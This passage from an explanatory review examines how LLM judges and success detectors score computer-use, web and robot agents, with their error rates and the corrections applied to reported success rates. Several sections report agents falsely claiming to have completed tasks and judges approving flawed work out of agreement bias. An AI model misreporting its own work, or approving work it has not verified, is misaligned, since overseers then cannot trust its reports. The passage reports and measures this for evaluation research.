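The judge agreed with people less about process than about outcome. Its kappa for process was 0.59 on the 140 attempts and 0.43 on the 106. Two human annotators also agreed less about process on the 106 attempts, with a kappa of 0.45, compared with 0.57 for outcome.

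### What a newer model changes

GPT-5.2 mostly made the older judges stricter. On the 140 attempts, the WebVoyager judge accepted far fewer failures with GPT-5.2, but it rejected 44% of the successes instead of 24%. WebJudge got worse overall because it rejected more than half of the successes. Both improved on the 106 attempts, but neither came close to the Universal Verifier. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design, not its model.

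Another of their experiments makes this less clear. They ran the Universal Verifier on the 140 attempts with seven different models, six of which are in this table:

| Model in the Universal Verifier | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| o3 | 0.72 | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0% | 28% |
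| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 7% | 21% |

When both used GPT-4o, the verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 and the WebVoyager judge 0.31, so the design clearly helps. But the verifier accepted 36% of failures with GPT-4o, so the near-zero false positive rate depends on the model as well. The rate did not fall steadily with newer models, since GPT-5.1 accepted more failures than the older o3.

Differences of a few hundredths between the better models mean little. The percentages are consistent with a set containing 59 failures, so the gap between 5% and 7% amounts to one attempt. The verifier's answers also vary between runs because the model writes a slightly different rubric each time. With identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71.

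### The same judge on different attempts

The WebVoyager judge agreed with people less often when other teams chose the attempts. Its builders tested it with GPT-4V on 300 tasks and found 85.3% agreement with people and a kappa of 0.70, which was as high as the agreement between their human annotators, according to Rosset and colleagues. In a later comparison, it agreed with people 78.7% of the time, while WebJudge agreed 85.7% of the time. On CUAVerifierBench, the WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 67% of the attempts in the set of 140 and 48% in the set of 106, and WebJudge agreed on 72% and 64%, respectively.

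These tests used different agents, tasks and annotators, and the WebVoyager judge also changed from GPT-4V to GPT-4o, so the figures can't show how much each change contributed. The mix of successes and failures can account for a lot of it, however. On the 106 attempts, the judge accepted 60% of failures and rejected 12% of successes. About 16% of those attempts had succeeded, which gives

0.16 × 0.88 + 0.84 × 0.40 ≈ 48%.

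If 85% of the attempts had succeeded, the judge would have agreed with people 81% of the time at the same error rates. High agreement on a capable agent's attempts is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge will do with an agent that mostly fails.

Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier to rescore attempts that benchmarks had already scored with their own judges. On WebVoyager, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's judge and 37.9% according to the verifier's outcome labels. For an agent based on GPT-5, the rate fell from 90.6% to 71.0%. On Online-Mind2Web, where WebJudge is the standard judge, Fara-7B's rate fell from 32.2% to 15.8%.

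No person labelled these attempts, so the lower figures come from a second judge. That judge rejects about a third of successes when checked against human labels, so 37.9% is probably too low. But 74.6% is hard to believe, because the judge that produced it accepted about half of Fara-7B's failures on both labelled sets.

### When people read the judge's reasons

Annotators labeled the 106 attempts in two stages. They first gave their own verdicts after seeing the task, the rubric without scores and the recorded attempt. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. The kappa of 0.58 in the comparison of judges is based on the labels after the second stage. The verifier's kappa against the independent first-stage labels was only 0.39.

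| Labels on the 106 attempts | Verifier's kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before annotators saw the verdict | 0.39 | 5% | 62% |
| After they saw it | 0.63 | 4% | 35% |

The 0.63 differs slightly from 0.58 because the latter is an average over three runs of the verifier.

The rates are consistent with annotators labelling 29 attempts as successes before they saw the verifier's verdict and 17 afterwards. The verifier accepted 15 attempts, and 11 of those were successes in both sets of labels. Agreement therefore rose because annotators withdrew 12 success labels, not because they recognised successes they had missed. Individual annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6% of the total), 31 of them from success to failure. The false negative rate of about a third rests on only 17 successes, so a few different labels would change it a lot.

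Many of the corrections seem to have been justified. In one task, a user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set sensible filters and sorted by price, so an annotator was inclined to accept the attempt. The verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same filtered list, which the annotator could check on the screenshot. In another task, the agent listed the services offered at UPS collection points. They sounded plausible, and the annotator had given credit for them, but no screenshot showed them.

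People may also defer to an explanation because it is detailed and confident. The two-stage design can't distinguish this from annotators correcting their own mistakes, because every annotator who changed a verdict had just read the judge's reasons. An experiment could distinguish the two by showing some annotators a wrong verdict with equally detailed reasons.

The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other depends on which labels are used. Rosset and colleagues compare the verifier's kappa of 0.58 with the kappa between two annotators, which was 0.57 before they saw the verifier's verdict and 0.53 afterwards. But the 0.58 is based on labels given after the annotators saw the verdict. With the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa is only 0.39, so it agrees with an annotator less than a second person would. If the annotators were right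 to change their labels, the verifier is better than an unaided annotator at noticing small errors. That would be a more interesting result than matching people, but it relies on labels that the verifier influenced.

The labels in *AgentRewardBench* are open to similar doubts. Rosset and colleagues had their own expert check 30 attempts that its annotators had called successes, all of them ended by the agent. The expert considered 8 to be failures. In one, the user had asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had opened one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, and the expert followed the same strict outcome rules as the verifier. Still, if even a few of these objections are correct, some judges got credit in 2025 for accepting failures, and some were marked wrong for rejecting them.

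### When the reference is a script

Many benchmarks avoid human labels by checking the result with a script, but scripts reject valid results that differ from what their writers expected. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence fails because the script accepts only the name. In *AgentRewardBench*, the scripts accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that annotators labeled successful.

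Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the scripts gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a success rate of 29.5% and the GPT-4o agent 25.6%. With human labels, the Qwen2.5-VL agent's rate was 33.3% and the GPT-4o agent's was 42.3%. A stricter annotator may also have marked some of the successes that the scripts missed as failures, so 55.9% is not an exact measure of how inaccurate the scripts are.

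*VeriCUA* takes its reference labels from each benchmark's official script when it compares judges on live machines, where a judge can read files and databases after the agent stops. The benchmarks are AndroidWorld for phone tasks, OSWorld for desktop tasks and ScienceBoard for scientific software. The judges are a VLM that looks at the final screenshot, a script that a model writes for each task, and *VeriCUA* itself. All of them use Gemini 3 Flash, as do the agents they judge.

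| Benchmark | Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accuracy | Attempts decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 69.7% | 15.4% | 78.4% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 84.8% | 16.9% | 82.4% | 100% |
| | *VeriCUA* | 87.9% | 7.7% | 90.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 75.0% | 27.9% | 73.4% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 78.1% | 25.9% | 75.9% | 100% |
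| | *VeriCUA* | 71.3% | 13.9% | 79.5% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 60.0% | 24.8% | 71.6% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 72.5% | 21.7% | 76.9% | 100% |
| | *VeriCUA* | 60.0% | 5.4% | 86.4% | 70% |

*VeriCUA* has the highest accuracy and accepts the fewest failures in all three. Its lead on ScienceBoard is smaller than it looks because the agent succeeded on only 23.7% of those tasks. A judge that rejected everything would be 76.3% accurate, better than the screenshot judge and about as good as the generated scripts. Balanced accuracy on ScienceBoard is about 77% for *VeriCUA* and 75% for the generated scripts. *VeriCUA* also declines to decide on 18% to 30% of attempts, which the comparison counts as rejections. On the rest, its accuracy is between 89% and 95%.

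The official scripts are wrong in some of these cases. On OSWorld, *VeriCUA* accepted 28 attempts that the script had marked as failures, and the researchers attribute about 18 of them to script errors. Removing those would lower *VeriCUA*'s false positive rate from 13.9% to between 5% and 6%, though the other judges' results would probably improve too.

The researchers also looked for wrong script labels in 814 recorded attempts from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. *VeriCUA* disagreed with the script on 81 of them. A model from a different family judged these 81 attempts without seeing either verdict. It agreed with *VeriCUA* on 51 and with the script on 20, and was unsure about 10. A second model could decide 51 of the cases and agreed with *VeriCUA* on 34 of those. Because the checking was done by models using only the recordings, the audit gives people a reason to inspect those labels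 but doesn't prove them wrong.

Scripts written by models need even more checking, and some builders include it in the process. In the system that generates training tasks for *ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a desktop task and its script. Another reviews whether the instruction is clear and the script's logic is sound. A third acts in a copy of the environment to test whether the goal is reachable and the script scores the result correctly. The system has produced more than 24,000 tasks. The generated scripts in the comparison with *VeriCUA* had no such review, and some looked for data in the wrong place.

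### Recordings with human labels

When *VeriCUA* has only a recording, some of its reference labels do come from people. OSReward is a collection of 1,019 recorded attempts on four kinds of platform with human labels, and 284 of them form a hard subset. The researchers also tested on recordings from the three benchmarks with scripts. They compared *VeriCUA* with a judge called TRM, which scores the attempt from 1 to 5 in one call, with CUAJudge, which checks a list of key points, and with OS-Themis, which checks milestones in order. They simplified the last two to a smaller number of model calls. The table shows balanced accuracy:

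| Judge | OSReward (people) | OSReward, hard subset (people) | WebArena (scripts) | AndroidWorld (scripts) | OSWorld (scripts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 83.1% | 64.8% | 79.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| CUAJudge | 82.6% | 62.5% | 81.8% | 90.7% | 78.2% |
| OS-Themis | 79.8% | 63.2% | 74.3% | 89.0% | 79.0% |
| *VeriCUA* | 86.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 94.1% | 81.2% |

*VeriCUA* leads in every column, but the simpler judge that comes with OSReward does at least as well on the full human-labelled set. That judge makes a single model call and reached 88.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, the model that *VeriCUA* uses. On the hard subset, *VeriCUA* was ahead, 68.3% to 65.2%. *VeriCUA* used about 350,000 tokens per recording, roughly ten times as many as TRM, CUAJudge and OS-Themis combined.

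Stronger models improved the single-call judge only slightly. With Claude Opus 4.8 it agreed with people on 90.0% of the full set and 69.7% of the hard subset, and with GPT-5.5 on 89.8% and 67.0%. None of these judges reached 70% on the hard subset, whatever the model or procedure.

### Long tasks that look finished

*AgentHorizon* focuses on attempts that are complete and competent but don't quite match the request. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related desktop tasks and carried out both, recording 166 hours on Windows, macOS and Linux. Pairing each recording with the other task's instruction produces a failure. In one recording, a person designs a logo in the drawing program Inkscape, recolours it in GIMP and exports it. The only error is that the logo has a pentagon, while the other task's instruction asks for a triangle.

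The benchmark has 1,373 items (523 successes and 850 failures), with a median length of 121 steps. Three open models each judged every item outside a small development set eight times. Items with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 went into the hard part, and the rest into the easy part. Some judges received the whole recording at once, and others worked as coding agents that could open screenshots and search the action log.

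| Judge | How it sees the recording | Successes accepted (hard) | Failures rejected (hard) | Balanced accuracy (hard) | Balanced accuracy (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
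| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a lot, made no difference to Gemini and hurt Qwen, an open model. Scores also depended on the software around the model. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and 77.2% in another, OpenCode. Qwen fell to 51.2% in a third, OpenHands, which is close to guessing.

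Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Qwen with the whole recording and Gemini with tools both have a balanced accuracy of about 78%, but Qwen accepts nearly all of the successes and more than a third of the failures, whereas Gemini accepts two thirds of the successes and a tenth of the failures. A team that wants few failures mislabeled as successes in its training data would choose Gemini, and one that doesn't want to underrate its agent might choose Qwen.

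The researchers also removed parts of the input. Without the instruction, Qwen accepted 99% of items, successes and failures alike, so the failures look like finished work. Its balanced accuracy was 49.1% with the instruction and only the last screenshot, and 57.7% with the instruction and the action log but no screenshots. A judge of these tasks has to find evidence in the middle of the recording.

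The hard part consists of items chosen because other models got them wrong, so scores on it don't estimate how well a judge does on ordinary long tasks. None of the failures come from an AI agent, so they include no crashes, loops or invented claims. A judge that can detect a pentagon may still accept an agent's false claim that it saved a file.

Success is hard to define over a hundred steps, even with thorough labelling. Each recording took about seven hours to make and label. People made all 850 recordings specifically to satisfy their instructions, but after review the researchers kept only 523 as successes. They dropped the other 327 because they could not resolve reviewers' concerns. The researchers did not measure how often two people agree when they label the same item independently.

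*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of tools more broadly, with 516 attempts at 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. In the file, database and office tasks, it replays the agent's recorded actions before the judge starts, so that the judge can inspect the actual end state. Judges that could use tools had an average F1 of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than the average for judges that only read the record of the attempt. There is still a lot of room for improvement, because a judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the attempts are successes, which is roughly the balance the researchers sought in the file and database tasks.

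In this benchmark, people labelled part of the search tasks, and six models voted on the rest. Scripts labelled the file, database and office tasks, and people then checked those labels. The office part, which is closest to the work of a desktop agent, has only 104 attempts.

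## Why do detectors accept failed attempts, and how far does that distort measured success rates?

Detectors accept failed attempts partly because they lack the evidence that would reveal the failure, and partly because general models tend to approve whatever they are shown. Together these errors can raise an agent's measured success rate by 15 percentage points or more, and they distort it most when the agent usually fails.

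### Evidence outside the detector's view

Some failures are visible at only one point in a long attempt. *VeriCUA* describes a phone task in which two of three judges accepted an attempt whose answer read well, although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent had chosen. In a long desktop task, the judges accepted a finished export, although a preview frame showed the text at the top instead of in the centre.

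A single wrong setting can have the same effect. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic gives the example of an agent that has to list items under $2,000 but sets the filter to $20,000 at step 34 of 160. Every later step looks correct. Zunic co-founded Browser Use, which sells browser agents. The company's first judge received the whole recording in one prompt, so it had only one chance to detect the error.

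Missing evidence causes false negatives too. If software shortens a recording to save space, the judge can no longer check some of the agent's true claims and treats correct answers as fabricated.

### The agent's own account

A judge that reads the agent's final answer may treat it as evidence. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the agent's recorded attempt supported, and wrote a justification.

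On live machines, *VeriCUA* rejected about 80% of false reports of completion, more than a judge that checked the final screenshot. That judge never received the agent's report, so a judge can accept a failed attempt without being misled by the agent's report.

### Partial fulfilment and side effects

Attempts that meet most of the request are easy to mistake for successes. Andrade and colleagues describe a shopping task in which the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and added the first result to the cart without comparing prices, and it never checked out. Judges that reasoned step by step still accepted the attempt.

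Robot detectors make similar mistakes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three models that score every frame of a robot video. In one video, a robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate, and some of the nuts missed the plate. Two of the models kept raising the score as the nuts spilled.

In another video, a robot was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, yet all three models gave high scores. They would probably be even worse at penalising damage that the instruction doesn't mention. Tian and colleagues think the models respond to movement towards the goal, which almost always accompanies success in the training data.

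Tian and colleagues tested this more widely by comparing the models' rankings of real robot attempts with human rankings. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did on picking and placing, and 52% to 62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. These figures measure ranking, so they don't show how many failures each model would accept.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues found that general models often accept flawed attempts even when they can correctly describe how the task should be done, which they call agreement bias. Navasardyan and colleagues also saw a tendency to judge attempts successful when the evidence in robot videos was ambiguous.

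Andrade and colleagues tested 14 models and settings as judges on about 1,300 attempts. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash made the VisualWebArena attempts and succeeded in 47% of them. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating computers, made the OSWorld attempts and succeeded in 22%. Each judge received all the screenshots and actions from an attempt and chose between success, partial success and failure. The researchers counted partial success as failure.

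The reference labels came from the benchmarks' scripts. The researchers first repaired errors in the VisualWebArena scripts, and the repaired versions matched human labels on 98% of a separate set of attempts.

Their remedy, self-grounded verification, has two steps. The model first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish such tasks. It then receives the whole attempt together with its own description, and judges the attempt. All the judges in this table use Gemini 2.5 Flash:

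| Judge | VisualWebArena: successes accepted | VisualWebArena: failures accepted | OSWorld: successes accepted | OSWorld: failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 53% | 97% | 37% |
| Same, without "partial success" as an option | 90% | 64% | 99% | 39% |
| Majority vote of eight answers | 92% | 52% | 97% | 38% |
| Extended built-in reasoning | 90% | 45% | 95% | 27% |
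| Self-grounded verification | 84% | 29% | 92% | 19% |

Voting made almost no difference, because on the failed VisualWebArena attempts a single answer was right only 48% of the time.

The model has to describe the procedure and judge the attempt in separate calls. When it did both in one call, it still accepted 51% of failures. Splitting the same prompt into two calls lowered this to 33%, and a dedicated first prompt lowered it to 29%. A model that can already see the attempt tends to describe a procedure that matches it. Rosset and colleagues had the same problem with their early rubrics.

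The bias appeared even when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so models favoring their own work cannot fully explain it. Andrade and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to please people at the expense of accuracy, but they did not test this.

Agreement bias is much weaker in stronger models. Across both benchmarks, GPT-4.1 mini accepted 60% of failures and GPT-5 accepted 22%. GPT-5 also rejected 14% of successes, so its errors were fairly balanced. Self-grounded verification lowered the share of failures GPT-5 accepted to 13%, and it still accepted almost as many successes. The judges that Rosset and colleagues ran with GPT-5.2 mostly rejected too many successes instead, so a builder can't assume that a detector is too lenient without measuring it.

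### Why a rare success makes a verdict less reliable

The harm done by a given false positive rate depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent makes N attempts and a share p of them succeed. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the detector's recall, and FPR its false positive rate. The detector then accepts TPR · p · N successes and FPR · (1 − p) · N failures. Dividing the accepted successes by all accepted attempts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

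precision = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)).

The screenshot judge that *VeriCUA* was compared with on ScienceBoard accepted 60% of successes and 24.8% of failures, and the agent succeeded on 23.7% of the tasks. This gives

(0.60 × 0.237) / (0.60 × 0.237 + 0.248 × 0.763) = 0.142 / 0.331 ≈ 43%.

In whole numbers, the judge accepted 24 of the 40 successes and 32 of the 129 failures, so most of the attempts it accepted had failed. The same judge would look very different with other agents:

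| True success rate | Precision of the same judge |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 23.7% | 43% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 91% |

To reach 90% precision on these ScienceBoard attempts with the same recall, the judge could accept only about 2% of failures.

### Recovering the true success rate

The share of attempts that the detector accepts, q, is often reported as the agent's success rate. It combines accepted successes and accepted failures:

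q = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the corrected success rate:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o accepted 76% of successes and 45% of failures on the 140 labelled attempts in CUAVerifierBench. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, this judge reports

0.76 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.574,

or 57%. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.574 − 0.45) / (0.76 − 0.45) = 0.40.

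With the same judge, an agent that never succeeds would have a measured success rate of 45%. False positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of 65%. Above that, the measured rate is too low, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score 73%. The measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.31, so an improvement of 10 points would appear as about 3.

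The correction depends on accurate error rates, which a builder has to estimate from labelled attempts. With 100 labelled failures, the standard error of a false positive rate near 45% is about 5 points. Estimating that rate at 40% instead of 45% would raise the corrected success rate from 40% to 48%.

### When the correction fails

The formula breaks down when the detector's error rates differ between agents. Andrade and colleagues measured this by having the same Gemini 2.5 Flash judge assess three agents on VisualWebArena, without self-grounded verification:

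| Agent built on | True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 84% | 63% rejected, 37% accepted | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 80% | 37% | 50% |

The last column is calculated with the formula for q. If a builder measured the error rates on the Gemini 2.5 agent and used them to correct the GPT-4o agent's measured success rate of 50.3%, the result would be (0.503 − 0.53) / (0.90 − 0.53), or about −7%. Using the Gemini 2.0 agent's error rates to correct the Gemini 2.5 agent's measured 70% gives 71%, although the true rate is 47%.

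In this example, the uncorrected rates put the agents in the right order, but a judge that accepts more of one agent's failures can rank that agent above a slightly better one.

A detector's error rate varies between agents because they fail in different ways. On OSWorld, three judges without self-grounded verification accepted an average of 59% of the failures that took at most 10 steps, but 11% of those that took more than 30. In long failures, the agent had often opened irrelevant applications or deleted files, which is easy to notice. A stronger agent's failures tend to look more like successes, so error rates measured on a weak agent may be too low for a stronger one. It is safest to label a sample of attempts from every agent in a comparison.

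### Eleven judges and the same attempts

In a Browser Use test, Zunic had 11 models judge the same 104 finished attempts by an agent built on GPT-5.5, changing nothing else. The measured success rate ranged from 62.5% with the strictest judge to 83.7% with the most lenient. The judges unanimously accepted 48 attempts and rejected 9, but they disagreed on the other 47.

Rerunning the agent changed the total much less. It solved about 89 of 106 tasks in each of five runs, although there were 40 tasks that it solved in some runs and failed in others.

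People labelled the 104 attempts, but Zunic doesn't report how often each judge matched those labels. The 21-point gap could therefore come from some judges accepting failures, others rejecting successes, or both. Some of it comes from unclear tasks. In one, the agent had to open a recommended "space" on a website and report how many followers one of its top contributors had. The recommendations page required a login, so the agent used a public space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges accepted the attempt and six rejected it.

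When a company compares its agent's score with a competitor's published score, the difference may come from the judges rather than the agents. Even a true gap of 10 points could disappear or reverse if the judges differ as much as the extremes in this test.

### Automated evaluation of real robots

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) compared automated evaluation of robots with human evaluation. Its stations run a robot control program, judge each attempt, and then use a second program to put the objects back. Each of six control programs made 100 attempts at each of five tasks, 50 under automated evaluation and 50 under human evaluation. The tasks included opening a drawer, putting a plastic eggplant in a sink and folding a cloth.

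The success detector was a small VLM that the researchers fine-tuned for each scene on about 1,000 images, which took less than 10 minutes to collect. It answered a question about the final image, such as "Is the drawer open?"

The automated and human success rates had an average Pearson correlation of 0.942, where 1 means that they lie exactly on a straight line. To measure how badly the automated system misordered the programs, the researchers compared each program with those that the two methods ranked on opposite sides of it, took the largest gap in human-measured success rate, and averaged these gaps across programs. The result was 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, so the system rarely reversed the order of programs that clearly differed. The system also reduced the human time needed by more than 99%.

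However, a high correlation doesn't show that the success rates are right. Because q is a linear function of p, a detector with a constant 45% false positive rate could still produce a perfect correlation. Navasardyan and colleagues also point out that Zhou and colleagues compared the whole system with people and did not test the detector separately.

Zhou and colleagues checked 50 attempts at putting the eggplant in the sink and found three that the system had wrongly counted as successes. If the other verdicts were right, these errors raised the measured success rate by 6 percentage points. The conditions were favourable for a detector, because the camera and lighting were fixed, the detector had trained on the same scene, and the final image usually shows whether a drawer is open.

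### What the remedies cost

Self-grounded verification adds only one model call. For the Gemini 2.5 agent on VisualWebArena, it would lower the reported success rate from 70% to 55%, closer to the true rate of 47%, and raise precision from 60% to 72%. The judge would also reject 16% of successes instead of 10%. Some of those rejections are reasonable. For example, the benchmark's script accepts an agent that buys the first search result when that is the right product, but the judge rejects this because the agent never checked the price.

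A stricter cutoff only works if the detector's scores are spread out. When Andrade and colleagues asked the model for a confidence score, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns raw scores into probabilities, barely helped because it can't separate attempts with the same score. Results improved when they asked the model eight times and used the share of "success" answers as the score. With a cutoff fitted to 605 labelled attempts, the share of failures accepted fell from 59% to 32%, but the share of successes accepted also fell, from 92% to 77%. Self-grounded verification did better on both measures without any labels.

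Abstention helped *VeriCUA* accept fewer failed attempts but left up to 30% of attempts undecided, and a success rate still has to account for them. If a detector accepts 30% of attempts and abstains on 20%, the true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, even if every verdict is right. Leaving out the undecided attempts would bias the rate if they were harder than the rest.

Combining several judgments makes the result steadier, but not necessarily more accurate. Browser Use now asks its judge for a score from 0 to 100, runs it three times and takes the median. In one test, changing a setting that shouldn't have mattered moved the pass rate by as much as 20 points but the average score by only half a point. The median also limits the effect of one odd verdict. If three runs score an attempt 96, 98 and 10, the median is 96.

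But the third run may have scored the attempt 10 because it detected the wrong filter at step 34. Taking the median then discards the only correct verdict, and the failure counts as a success. Browser Use tried having a fourth model settle such disagreements, but its decisions varied so much that the final figure became less stable. Zunic accepts missing a few real errors to get a stable figure.

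**Real examples of failure** address the cause more directly. Tian and colleagues added examples of failed robot attempts to the prompt of GVL, which in their tests used GPT-5 to score each frame. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved agreement with human rankings by about 8% on simple tasks like picking and placing. For pouring and tool use, they also had to include a score for every frame of a failed attempt, which improved agreement by about 10%.

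The researchers call for more "bad" robot data in their paper's title, but in this experiment they changed only the prompt and trained nothing. They also took the descriptions of failure from human comments on the same tasks they used for testing, so the gain may be smaller on a task with no recorded failures. Liang and colleagues provide stronger evidence for collecting real failures, because their detector separated successes from failures better after training on them.

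Tian and colleagues also discuss an alternative to collecting failures, which is to have the model estimate its own uncertainty. They object that successes alone can't reveal the false positive rate. With 1,000 recorded successes, a builder can choose a cutoff that accepts 90% of them, but can't tell what share of failures would also pass. The precision formula and the corrected success rate both require that share, so a builder who wants to use either has to collect and label some failures.

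## How does a detector decide when an agent should stop or try again?

An attempt can end in one of three ways. The agent may declare itself done, as a web agent does when it stops and reports an answer. A separate detector may check that declaration and send the agent back to try again. Or a detector may watch the whole attempt and end it at any point because the task looks complete or the attempt seems to be failing.

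Accepting an agent's claim of success without checking it takes no extra work, but agents often report success on tasks they haven't completed. A detector can check only when the agent claims to have finished the task or a step of it, or it can watch throughout and give a verdict every few moments. Watching throughout gives it many more chances to be wrong.

### Checking a claim and trying again

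*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to plan a robot's steps and gave the model a success detector's verdicts as text. If the robot had failed to pick up a can, the model could repeat the step or plan a different one. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used one GPT-4 call to write a program for a Minecraft task and another to read the player's state, judge whether the task was complete and criticise the attempt if it wasn't. Without this check, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items.

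Pan and colleagues applied the idea to websites in 2024. When their judge rejected an attempt, the agent wrote notes on what had gone wrong and tried again with them in its prompt. This raised a GPT-4 agent's success rate on WebArena by 29% relative to its low starting rate.

Some arithmetic shows what limits such gains. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p and gets one more attempt whenever the detector rejects the first. In terms of the detector's TPR and FPR, the success rate rises by

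p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR).

If an agent succeeds 40% of the time and retries once when its detector rejects an attempt, a detector that accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures would raise its success rate to 54%. A perfect detector would raise it to 64%, and one that guesses at random would add nothing. The gain is largest for an agent that succeeds half the time. Even a perfect detector does little for an agent that nearly always fails, because the retry will probably fail too.

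The formula assumes that the second attempt starts fresh and that its chance of success doesn't depend on why the first one failed. A benchmark can reset a website between attempts, but a robot has to continue from wherever it left the objects.

Pacaud and colleagues measured how much retries help robots. They added Guardian, their fine-tuned vision-language model, to 3D-LOTUS++, a system in which a language model splits a task into steps and a separate program carries out the movements. Guardian checks the plan and then each step after the robot finishes it. When it detects a failure, the system either replans using Guardian's written explanation or repeats the step, up to three times.

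In simulation, Guardian raised the average success rate on ten unfamiliar tasks from 45% to 54%, with 100 attempts per task. The VLM it was built from, used as the checker without any robot training, reached 49%. With Guardian, success rose from 54% to 75% at opening the top drawer and from 7% to 31% at sliding a block, but only from 38% to 42% at lifting a red duck. A robot that lifts the duck 38% of the time would succeed 85% of the time if it had a perfect checker and four independent tries. Either Guardian missed many of the failures or the robot kept making the same mistake, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

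Pacaud and colleagues also ran three tasks on a real robot arm, such as stacking cups and putting food in a box. In half of the attempts, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one. These are the totals over the three tasks:

| Conditions | No checker | VLM without robot training | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| With interference | 9 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

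Guardian helped most when someone interfered, probably because the original system could not notice that an object had moved. The untrained VLM also helped in that case, but under normal conditions the robot did better with no checker than with the VLM. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the VLM being poor at telling successes from failures. An unnecessary retry can do harm in a real room, since a robot that repeats a finished step may knock over the cups it has just stacked.

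### Judging an attempt before it is over

A detector that judges a finished recording has all the evidence the camera captured. Chen's RoboJev counts an attempt as a success only if the task is complete at the end, so an unfinished attempt or a dropped object is a failure.

If a builder asks RoboJev halfway through a task whether it has succeeded, the right answer is almost always "no", whether the robot is on course or dropped the object ten seconds ago, so a "no" gives no reason to stop. A "yes" during the task is also less final than one based on a finished recording. A robot can put a cup on a shelf and then knock it off while pulling its arm back. A finished recording would show the cup falling, but a live detector may already have reported success.

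In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found the same ambiguity when they used a VLM to monitor a robot, because a slow robot that is doing well can look just like one that is stuck. Their prompt therefore includes the time elapsed and the time limit, so that the model can estimate whether the robot will finish. The model also needed to see how the scene had changed. In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, GPT-4o reported failure for every attempt, including the successes, when it received only one image. With video, it correctly reported no failure for 91% of the successes.

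### How errors add up over repeated checks

Suppose a detector looks for success and ends the attempt as soon as it answers "yes". On an unfinished task, it wrongly answers "yes" 5% of the time. If it checks 20 times before the agent finishes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If a detector wrongly reports success on 5% of its checks of unfinished tasks, and its errors are independent, it would stop nearly two thirds of attempts too early over 20 checks. To keep the chance of a false stop at 5% over all 20 checks, the error rate for each check would have to fall to about 0.26%. The builder could achieve this by raising the cutoff for declaring success, but the detector would then miss more real successes.

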